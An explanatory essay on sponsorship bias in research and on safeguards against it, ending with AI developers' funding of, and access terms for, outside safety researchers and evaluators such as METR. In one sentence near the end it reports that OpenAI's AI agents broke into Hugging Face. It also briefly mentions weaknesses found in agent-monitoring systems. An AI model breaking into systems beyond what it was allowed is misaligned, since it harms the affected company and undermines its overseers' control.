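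The third test compared the agency's discussion of the final rule with the company's own comment. The discussion was 0.16 standard deviations closer to the comment (about 0.06 to 0.26) when a recent grantee had commented on the same rule. Agencies that often name commenters also mentioned the company about a third more often in these cases. Accounting for what the company spent on lobbying the agency did not change these results. However, an agency may discuss a comment at length to reject it, and Bertrand and colleagues did not measure whether the rules became more favourable to the company. The results could also arise because a company that cares a great deal about a rule both writes a better comment and mobilises its grantees.

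Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for the overall pattern. Nonprofits may sell their comments, or companies may fund nonprofits that already agree with them so that those groups can afford to comment. One of their examples fits both explanations. Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which promotes affordable housing, and the next year both objected to a proposed mortgage rule. The institute warned that a 20% deposit would keep first-time buyers from owning a home. A group with its aims had good reason to believe this without a grant, and Bertrand and colleagues do not accuse either party of deception.

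Grants can mislead a regulator even when they don't change any group's position. Suppose ten nonprofits would each judge a proposed rule honestly, but none can afford to comment. Seven of them would oppose a bad rule, and three would oppose a good one. A company that dislikes the rule gives grants to three opponents. In either case the regulator receives three honest objections and no support, so the comments provide no evidence about whether the rule is good. A regulator that does not know about the grants will still count the three objections against the rule.

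Bertrand and colleagues estimate that companies gave about $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as their donors, equal to 47% of what the companies spent lobbying the agencies in the sample. That total includes grants for every purpose, many of which probably had nothing to do with regulation. But it leaves out companies' direct donations, which are harder to trace than foundation grants and therefore better suited to secret influence.

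### Judging arguments on their merits

Defenders of industry-funded groups often say, correctly, that an argument is right or wrong whoever pays for it. Ignoring this can do harm. *Warning* (Phillips, 2007) describes a journal's call for papers on political threats to epidemiology. Every submission concerned anti-tobacco activists rather than industry or government, and Phillips accuses influential activists of harming legitimate scientists. The submissions to one journal cannot show which threat is more common, but anyone who can dismiss a scientist by naming a funder has less reason to look for errors in the work.

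A reader can assess the threshold for relative risks without knowing that Philip Morris promoted it. The threshold has some merit, because people who live with smokers also differ from other people in their diet and habits, and such differences can more easily produce a relative risk of 1.3 than one of 5. But a fixed threshold doesn't account for how well a study dealt with those differences, how many other studies agree, or what toxicologists have found.

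The proposal also ignores how many people are exposed. Suppose 1% of unexposed people develop a disease. An exposure that multiplies the risk by 1.3 and affects ten million people causes 30,000 extra cases, while one that triples the risk for 10,000 workers causes 200. Regulators who acted only when an exposure at least doubled the risk would address the second and disregard the first. The proposal is therefore wrong regardless of who sponsored it, and the sponsor's identity only explains why it was made.

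Much of what advocacy groups tell the public, however, is hard to check. When TASSC claimed that studies had not shown second-hand smoke to cause cancer, most readers had to decide whether to trust it. APCO knew this, which is why it wanted reporters who would do less checking. Philip Morris could have published the same claims under its own name if it had expected people to judge them only on their content. A Monsanto executive reasoned similarly about a campaign to defend the weedkiller Roundup through groups the company funded. In a 2010 email that Bertrand and colleagues quote, the executive wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background" to protect the credibility of the information.

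Sponsors can also keep evidence from readers. In 1970 Philip Morris bought a German laboratory through a Swiss company to conceal its involvement. McKee and his colleagues later found that the laboratory had conducted more than 800 studies between 1981 and 1989 on sidestream smoke, which comes off the burning end of a cigarette. It left unpublished more than 100 animal studies in which this smoke was often more toxic than what smokers inhale.

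As a journal editor, McKee published a paper on how women married to smokers differ from other women. Such differences could help the tobacco industry blame something other than smoke for these women's illnesses. McKee found nothing wrong with the paper. He then discovered that the industry had paid its author, Ragnar Rylander, who had denied any links. Rylander sued two anti-tobacco campaigners for libel in Geneva and lost, and the court noted that he had altered his results at least once after consulting Philip Morris. The paper may still be correct, but readers who knew about the payments could have asked what else Rylander had found.

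### Undisclosed company ties in AI policy

A dispute about AI regulation raises some of the same questions, although it does not involve a front group. In 2024, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should adopt far-reaching policies only for risks that meet "a high evidentiary standard". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024 the seventeen researchers added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies.

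Nothing in this account suggests that a company paid for the article or set its agenda, and twelve of the authors had no such undisclosed ties. Casper and colleagues could also discover the ties without the kind of court order needed to reveal Philip Morris's role in TASSC. But a policymaker who read only the article would have thought all the authors were writing purely as academics.

Casper and colleagues compare such calls for evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. They print unlabelled quotations from 1965, 1990 and 2024 and invite readers to guess which are about AI. The quotations sound alike, but people who sincerely think the evidence is weak would use the same words. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based AI policy as one group.

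Their better argument, which does not depend on who employs the authors, is that AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems and can choose what to disclose. A government that waits for strong evidence before acting may therefore never receive it. They conclude that the first rules should require companies to produce and share that evidence. Someone who wants a high standard of proof for stricter regulation could agree with that, and the 2024 article called for incident reporting and a registry, although it did not say what regulators should do to bring them about.

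## Which safeguards have been shown to reduce the effect

Disclosure is the most familiar safeguard and takes the least control away from a sponsor. In the AI policy article, it would have meant listing the missing affiliations. Pre-registration takes away more control, because researchers have to name their main outcome before they see the data. A sponsor loses the most control when it pays for the work but someone else chooses who does it. This last arrangement has the best experimental evidence, though that evidence comes from pollution audits in India, not from scientific research.

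### Whether readers adjust for disclosures

Disclosing a study's funder protects readers only if they respond sensibly. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) asked 269 American specialists in internal medicine to read summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. The researchers randomly varied the quality of each trial's methods and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder.

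According to NEJM's summary of a study it published, doctors trusted trials more when the methods were better. But whatever the quality of the methods, they had less confidence in trials funded by drug companies and were less willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. They trusted NIH-funded trials most.

This worried Kesselheim's team, who thought that a trial's methods should matter more than its funder, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012). Some discount is reasonable, because standard quality checks do not capture the funding effect, but it is hard to know how large the discount should be. A doctor cannot tell from a company's name whether the company left two other trials unpublished or chose too low a dose of a rival's drug, so applying the same discount to every sponsored trial will be too harsh on some and too lenient on others.

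The experiment may also exaggerate how much doctors react. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out that the participants knew the trials were fictional and that the researchers were studying funding disclosures. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a similar experiment with Dutch psychiatrists, disclosing industry funding made no difference to how credible or relevant they found a trial of a fictional antipsychotic. Psychiatrists who met drug company representatives or received company money found the trial more credible than their colleagues did. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, an experiment with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure greatly affected their confidence in a trial's conclusions.

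### How disclosure changes advice

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who discloses. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of jars of coins seen only briefly and from a distance. Other students, the advisers, examined the jars closely and suggested a value. The guessers always earned more for accuracy, and so did some advisers. In two other groups, the advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and the guessers were told of this conflict in only one of them.

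The table gives the main results for the 147 students in Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
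| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated about twice as much when the guessers knew about the conflict. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, but the gap between the average suggestion and the average guess grew by only $2.67, so the guessers did not fully correct for the extra exaggeration. Their typical error was 30% larger with disclosure than without it. Their earnings also fell, although the drop was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

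With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice offset students' tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual guesses were further from the truth than without disclosure. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that guessers also earned less with disclosure in a later version using house prices, about which participants had better information.

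Advisers may exaggerate because they expect others to discount their advice, or because they feel that warning people makes the bias fair. Some evidence supports both explanations. In one follow-up, participants considered misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. In another, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased to remain believable.

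Disclosing a conflict of interest can make people more likely to follow bad advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which advisers earned a prize if the other person chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers recommended the worse lottery, 52% of people took it without disclosure and 81% with disclosure. After disclosure, people trusted the advice less but felt awkward rejecting it, because that would imply the adviser was corrupt. The effect weakened when they could choose in private, had time to think, or learned about the conflict from someone other than the adviser.

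This pressure probably matters more when a doctor advises a patient than when someone reads a journal article, because the reader already has privacy and time. Exaggeration could affect articles, but scientists reporting a trial have less freedom than the coin-jar advisers, who could give any number they liked. Scientists have the most freedom when they write a review or word a conclusion. The coin-jar experiments don't show whether they use that freedom more once a journal makes them disclose their funding.

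Some experiments have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that it works best in experiments that make the adviser's lies unrealistically obvious. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. But this seemed to work only if they received both at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. Competition may also help. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) suggests that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers who care about their reputations compete for clients.

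Funding disclosure is still useful even if individual readers misuse it. Researchers need it to compare sponsored studies with others, and reviewers need it to decide which trials to examine more closely.

### Carrying disclosures into reviews

Doctors often read a meta-analysis instead of the trials it combines, so a disclosure in a trial report helps them only if the meta-analysis repeats it. *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in meta-analyses of drug trials* (Benea, Turner and colleagues, 2020) examined 29 meta-analyses published in leading journals in 2017 and 2018. All 29 included a statement about their own authors' conflicts of interest, but only 13 (45%) reported who had funded the trials. Two reported the trial authors' financial ties, and none reported whether any trial author worked for a drug company.

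This was still an improvement on 2009, when only 2 of 29 comparable meta-analyses reported trial funding. Cochrane began to require this information in 2012, and all three Cochrane reviews in the later sample included it, compared with 3 of the 15 meta-analyses from specialist journals. Three reviews are too few to show that the rule works, but an earlier check of 151 Cochrane reviews found that only 46 (30%) reported trial funding. In the later sample, no journal's instructions to authors mentioned reporting trial funding.

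Reviewers who do report the funding then have to decide what to do about it. Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* page describes questions for judging whether a trial raises "notable concern". According to Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, in *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, reviewers assess the funder and the main academic researchers, then the trial as a whole. They also record whether they had enough information to judge, which separates a trial with no worrying conflicts from one whose authors disclosed too little.

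Reviewers can then analyse the two groups of trials separately. Suppose six equally large trials with notable concern find that a drug reduces deaths by 20% on average, and four without it find a 5% reduction. Pooling all ten gives about 14%, which hides the difference between the groups. Comparing the groups reveals that difference but does not show which estimate is right.

Judging whether a conflict could have affected a trial makes more sense than just noting who paid. Nejstgaard and colleagues found larger benefits in studies of whether commercial funders could influence a trial, but not in studies of commercial funding alone. However, the evidence about TACIT so far covers how it was built and whether users liked it, not whether it makes reviews more accurate. In a pilot, users were generally positive but wanted more guidance on what to do when information was missing. When every trial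 of a drug raises concern, reviewers using TACIT still have no other trials to compare them with, and the tool cannot recover trials that a company never published.

### Large heart trials before and after registration

Pre-registration limits what researchers can do after seeing their results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. The trials' investigators had registered all the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

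Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers almost always publish them, so registration is unlikely to have worked here by revealing unpublished failures. It could have worked by stopping researchers from presenting whichever outcome looked best as the main one. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to switch to a favourable outcome, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have looked successful, almost the same share as before 2000.

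But other things changed besides registration. All the later papers clearly named a main outcome, compared with 77% of the earlier ones. The share with a diagram accounting for every patient rose from 17% to 56%. Regulators were also approving fewer new heart drugs, which may mean companies had fewer good ones to test. Patients in the later trials may have been receiving better standard care, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. Placebo use hardly changed, so tougher comparators do not explain the fall.

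The trials' main outcomes changed too. Going by the outcomes Kaplan and Irvin list, about 16 of the 30 earlier trials used surrogates such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with about 4 of the 25 later ones. Surrogates are easier to improve than survival. The shift away from them can't explain the whole fall, because the success rate among trials with clinical outcomes also dropped, from about 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Since every later trial was registered and no earlier trial was, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000.

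It is also weak evidence about the funding effect itself, because a public agency was the main funder of all 55 trials. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the later trials, but the earlier papers often did not report whether companies had contributed. At most, the fall shows that publicly funded researchers also benefit from choosing outcomes late. The sponsorship effect that Oostrom measured declined after 2005, which is more direct evidence that registration narrows the gap between sponsors, although other rules also changed then.

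A registered plan helps only if someone compares it with the published article. The FDA had the plans for the antidepressant trials that Turner's team studied, yet journals still published some of the trials as positive when the agency had judged otherwise. Journal readers had no easy way to see the plans. A public registry gives them one, but editors and reviewers still have to check it.

### A research institute with two opposing funders

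A sponsor can also let others choose the research projects. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies the health effects of air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor vehicle industry each provide about half of its core funding, but neither chooses its studies. One committee of scientists selects and oversees the research, and a separate committee reviews the results. The institute publishes its findings whether or not they favor either sponsor.

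The Health Effects Institute's best-known project was a reanalysis of the Six Cities study. In 1993, Harvard researchers reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other differences between residents. The EPA relied partly on this study when it proposed stricter limits on fine particles. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard agreed to give the data to the institute, which chose an outside team led by Daniel Krewski. In 2000 the team reported a difference of 28%, and the link with pollution remained when they tried other statistical methods and accounted for more differences between people and cities.

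Car makers had paid for half of the institute, so they would have found it hard to dismiss this result as the EPA's work, and the EPA could not have dismissed the opposite result as the industry's. By contrast, the consultants who reanalysed the data on diesel and lung cancer in miners had clients on only one side of the dispute. But the institute's reanalysis is only one case, and it confirmed the original finding, so it cannot show whether joint funding reduces bias.

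Pooling money from several funders is not enough by itself. Like the Health Effects Institute, the Center for Indoor Air Research had several funders and a scientific board, but its funders were all tobacco companies that wanted the same answers. The Health Effects Institute differs because its funders have opposing interests and scientists choose its projects.

### Randomly assigned pollution auditors in Gujarat

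Duflo's team tested a similar separation between payment and control in a randomised experiment in Gujarat, India. Heavily polluting factories there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Factories could choose lenient auditors, so auditors had a reason to become known for leniency. Some audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that the auditors did not take them all.

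Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of about $900 per audit, nearly twice what other factories reported paying.
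3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without telling the factories when they would come.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more, with fees ranging from about $700 to $1,050.

The engineers also checked some factories under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors seem to have invented readings just low enough to pass without attracting attention.

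The table covers all the pollutants. The percentages for the new system and the auditors' percentage for the old one are calculated from the published estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to independent engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Excess reported by auditors | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

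The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported pollution levels more honestly when the factory did not hire and pay them, so finding more honest auditors cannot explain the result.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old system, and the dirtiest ones had improved most. The factories had good reason to take accurate reports seriously, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of nearly 10% of them in the year before the experiment.

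Duflo and colleagues introduced all parts of the new system together, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A higher fee would achieve little without checks, because a factory could still bribe the auditor. Checks would be weaker if factories could still choose their auditors, because lenient auditors would still attract clients. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements.

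Like the Gujarat auditors, Murrie's forensic experts had random assignments and fixed pay, but they favoured the side they thought had hired them. The auditors had no such client, and they knew that someone might check their work. This supports the view that no single safeguard is enough.

The result may not apply easily to research. Another team can measure a chimney's emissions again within two weeks, but repeating a clinical trial can take years. Auditors follow a standard procedure and are fairly interchangeable, while a study may need one of the few scientists who know how to do it. The regulator had also decided in advance what to measure, so the experiment did not test what happens when a sponsor chooses the question.

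### Which step each safeguard protects

A safeguard can work well at one step of the research and still leave a sponsor free to influence another. The table matches each safeguard to the ways sponsors can affect research.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers' ignorance of who paid | The question, design, analysis and publication |
| TACIT | Reviewers treating all trials alike | Unpublished trials, and topics where every trial raises concern |
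| Pre-registration | Changing the main outcome, or hiding that a study exists | The question, comparator, dose and choice of researchers |
| Joint fund with independent selection | The sponsor's choice of questions and researchers | Access to the sponsor's products and data |
| Random assignment, central pay and checks | Shopping for a lenient auditor, and false measurements | The choice of what to measure |

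Pre-registration does not fix a badly chosen research question. A company can register a trial that compares its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, follow the plan exactly and publish every result, although the registry entry may help a careful reader notice the unequal doses. Registration also does not override a contract that lets the sponsor veto publication, though it does let outsiders see that a study took place and ask what happened to the results.

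A joint fund can choose the question but cannot always supply what researchers need to answer it. Scientists can measure pollution in a street without a car maker's permission, but they need a manufacturer's cooperation to test its unapproved drug, or an AI company's to examine its unreleased model. Either company can then favour researchers whose methods suit it, or demand to review their papers, even if it funds none of their work. Preventing this would require someone other than the company to decide who gets access and on what terms.

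Some of the Gujarat checks could be adapted to research at a lower cost than repeating whole studies. An independent body could obtain the raw data from a random sample of sponsored trials and rerun the planned analyses, as Krewski's team did for one disputed study. Researchers would not know in advance which trials it would pick. This would catch misreported results, but it would not correct an unfair comparison in a trial's design.

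## How AI developers pay for outside safety research

AI developers support outside safety research with money, free use of their models and access to internal information. How much control they keep over the research depends on the terms. A developer may pay for projects that someone else has chosen, or choose the projects and leave decisions about publication to the researchers. It can also sponsor research without paying anything, by giving an evaluator access to an unreleased model.

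### Grants through a government fund

*The Alignment Project*, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes a fund launched in 2025 for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Four of the backers sell AI models or the computing power to run them: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes a rival called Claude), Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The others include philanthropic funders, private investors, and government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

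OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), or roughly a fifth of the fund's total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that this money does not influence how the fund selects projects, and only lets it support more of those that have already passed review. At the average grant of about £450,000, the contribution would pay for about 12 more projects.

If the fund works this way, OpenAI has little opportunity for industrial selection because it does not pick the researchers, though it can still choose which fund to support. The Alignment Project supports work in fields such as game theory, cryptography and cognitive science. Some of that work could show that a popular safety technique fails, which would be awkward for a company that relies on it, but it is much less likely to show whether ChatGPT harms its current users. The scientific board of the tobacco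 companies' Center for Indoor Air Research likewise chose mostly projects on pollutants other than smoke. The comparison is only partly fair, since alignment research does concern the risks of the funders' own products.

The institute also relies on AI developers. It tells potential recruits that its staff have "priority access to top models", and access to unreleased models presumably depends on the developers' cooperation. That does not mean the institute favours them, but an intermediary protects research from a donor's influence only to the extent that it can displease the donor without losing something it needs.

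### Grants that OpenAI awards itself

OpenAI keeps more control over its $5 million grant programme on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17. A panel of internal experts and advisers chooses the projects, each of which can receive up to $1 million, according to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026). The panel considers scientific rigour, whether the findings would be trustworthy even if they were unfavourable to AI companies, and how well the work complements OpenAI's own research. It may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT.

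That preference is not necessarily self-serving. OpenAI is inviting scientists to study its main product, which a critic of the company would probably also want. The Council for Tobacco Research, by contrast, paid scientists to study stress and genes.

The rules on publication are weaker. Researchers have to give OpenAI a final report, which OpenAI strongly encourages but does not require them to publish. An unwelcome finding could therefore go unread outside OpenAI, even if the company never tried to suppress it. Most academics want to publish, but a team that hopes for another grant may be slower to write up a result that would disappoint the funder. Grantees may also have to sign an agreement with further terms, which the announcement does not set out. Those terms matter because a contract clause allowed a drug company to block Betty Dong's thyroid study.

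The timetable may also affect which studies get funded. OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants by 13 November 2026 and wants an update in the first quarter of 2027, at most four and a half months later. A survey could produce early findings by then, but a study that follows children from 13 to 17 could not. OpenAI asks for early findings only "where appropriate", so it does not rule out longer studies, but it may give preference to projects that can inform policy in the near or medium term.

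Two months later, OpenAI announced $2 million for a research network on AI and children, with better protection for the researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*, a summary of the company's statement *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, the teams control their own conclusions. OpenAI also said the findings will be published even if negative or inconclusive. It did not name the teams or say how they would divide the money.

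The network's grant will help develop tools for measuring the risks and benefits of AI for children. If pupils who use a chatbot finish their homework in half the time but remember less of it a month later, a tool that measures speed would show a benefit, while one that tests memory would show a harm. Both results would be accurate, like those of drug trials with different endpoints, so it matters who chooses the tools as well as who writes the conclusions.

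OpenAI also pays for research on AI policy. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* offers a total of $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. OpenAI says that independent organisations can challenge assumptions, including its own. More than 400 people and organisations applied. With so many proposals, a funder could easily practise industrial selection, which means choosing researchers who are already likely to reach conclusions it favours, but the number of applicants doesn't show that OpenAI did this.

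### Credits and fellowships

Support in kind limits researchers' choice of topic more directly than money does. Thinking Machines Lab offered safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning AI models (training existing models further on new examples). The company had recently released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The credits are of little use to a researcher who wants to interview people harmed by a chatbot or test a competitor's closed model.

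Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests several research questions but welcomes others. Its suggestions include whether a model's safeguards can survive fine-tuning by someone who wants to remove them, and whether training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly elsewhere. A company that releases open-weight models would benefit from evidence that they can be made safe. But the answers to some of the suggested questions could embarrass it, and the company says that even proof that lasting safeguards are impossible would be useful.

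The company also suggests measuring "marginal risk", the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do. This is reasonable, because withholding a model achieves little if attackers have equally good alternatives. But the result depends on what the model is compared with, as it does in a drug trial. Suppose 10 in 100 attackers can carry out some attack with existing tools, and a new model raises that to 13. Its marginal risk is 3 in 100. If the next model raises the number to 16, its marginal risk is also 3 in 100, because the first model now counts as an existing tool. After five such releases, 25 in 100 attackers can carry out the attack, although the marginal risk of each release was only 3 in 100.

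The OpenAI Safety Fellowship supports individuals instead of projects. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, it runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing power, credits for OpenAI's models and mentoring from OpenAI staff, but no access to the company's internal systems. They can work in the Berkeley offices of Constellation, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. Each fellow has to produce substantial work, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models).

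Fellows therefore work closely with the company's staff but have no more access to its internal systems than other outsiders. Mentoring may well improve their research, since OpenAI employs many people who understand these systems. It could also make fellows see problems as OpenAI does. The forensic experts in Murrie's study took sides after one short meeting, while these fellows may work with their mentors for almost five months and hope for a job afterwards. But the experts had been told there were two opposing sides, and a fellow testing whether a model is robust may not think of the work as having sides.

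### Evaluators who refuse payment

Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety practices. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. An evaluator may rely on repeated contracts with one developer. Its staff may own shares in a company they used to work for, or hope to work for one they are assessing. Koivula and Tlaie compare these conflicts of interest with those of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud.

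METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems, avoids some of these problems by relying on donations. It says it has accepted no funding from AI companies except significant amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for use of their models. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supplied tokens and access, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

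METR's rules used to be looser. In an earlier appeal for donations in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR would take money from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. Barnes admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now refuses any donation made by an employee of a frontier AI company or at an employee's direction.

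METR can also be stricter because it has money from donors. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes about $17 million from a group of donors organised by the Audacious Project. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It needs this much partly because it competes with AI companies for staff. Barnes wrote that the companies' rapidly rising pay made it harder to hire the researchers METR needed. An evaluator without its own money may have to choose between taking the companies' money and hiring people who know less about the models.

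METR could use donations to buy tokens for models already on sale instead of accepting free ones from developers. But only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model or to internal records, so METR would still depend on developers for that access even if it refused payment from them.

### Access and permission to publish

METR had no formal arrangements with developers in its early years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement that describes informal tests before models were released, with some private access and free computing credits from the companies. METR said at the time that evaluators needed formal agreements and commitments on access.

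METR now has such an arrangement with Anthropic. In October 2026, six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* explains that researchers had worried about developers influencing independent reviews by controlling access and publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess, which addresses one of Koivula and Tlaie's concerns.

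Terms vary among evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which is based on a TechCrunch report, describes the three levels shown in the table.

| Level | Evaluator named | What it sees | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | SecureBio | Enough for a narrow review | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Middle | None | More information | Needs no approval |
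| Highest | METR | Almost as much as an employee | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can request limited redactions |

Anthropic has a plausible reason to require its permission before some reviews are published. SecureBio works on biological risks, and a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a weapon might be dangerous. But the requirement still lets the company block publication, and outsiders cannot tell how often a company has done so unless they know how many reviews took place.

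METR's terms are much stronger. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can then tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic compares this arrangement to the way bank regulators station inspectors permanently inside large banks. Those inspectors have legal authority, however, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

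### A report with most of the best evidence removed

Anthropic had broader rights to redact another METR report, published on 5 November 2026. METR had spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before. Its main estimate was that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

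According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, which left the public relying on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that "we redacted a lot". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said this was because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make AI more dangerous.

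The second reason could be a good one, but it would lead to the same redactions as the first. Only people who have seen the missing evidence can judge how much of it would help a competitor. METR has seen it, so its willingness to stand by its conclusions is some evidence for them. McCandlish also said that METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions, and that this work was separate from the new arrangement for evaluators inside the company. The work therefore does not show how Anthropic will use the narrower redaction rights it agreed to in October.

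METR published criticism of a risk report that Anthropic released in August. It compared the report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In March, a METR employee had spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards, which is encouraging, but a company benefits from hearing about weaknesses it can fix. It would be harder for an evaluator to stay independent if its findings gave the company reason to delay a profitable model.

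It is also hard to say whether the November report suited Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. But its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, so the finding also made the company look inconsistent. Researchers who count favourable drug studies can usually tell which result the manufacturer wanted. To do the same for AI evaluations, they would first need a rule for deciding what each developer wanted, and they could reasonably disagree about how to classify a report like this one.

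### Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

An evaluator that refuses AI companies' money may still depend on donors who own shares in those companies. One such donor is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial arm and owns a large stake in it. The Foundation has pledged $1 billion in grants, after an earlier pledge of $25 billion that had no timeline, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants to Address AI’s Impact*. The teen research grants came from the commercial arm, OpenAI Group, not from the Foundation. If a paper thanks only "OpenAI" for its funding, readers may not know which of the two paid.

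Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. OpenAI asked Redwood and one other organisation to investigate after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues from this that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies.

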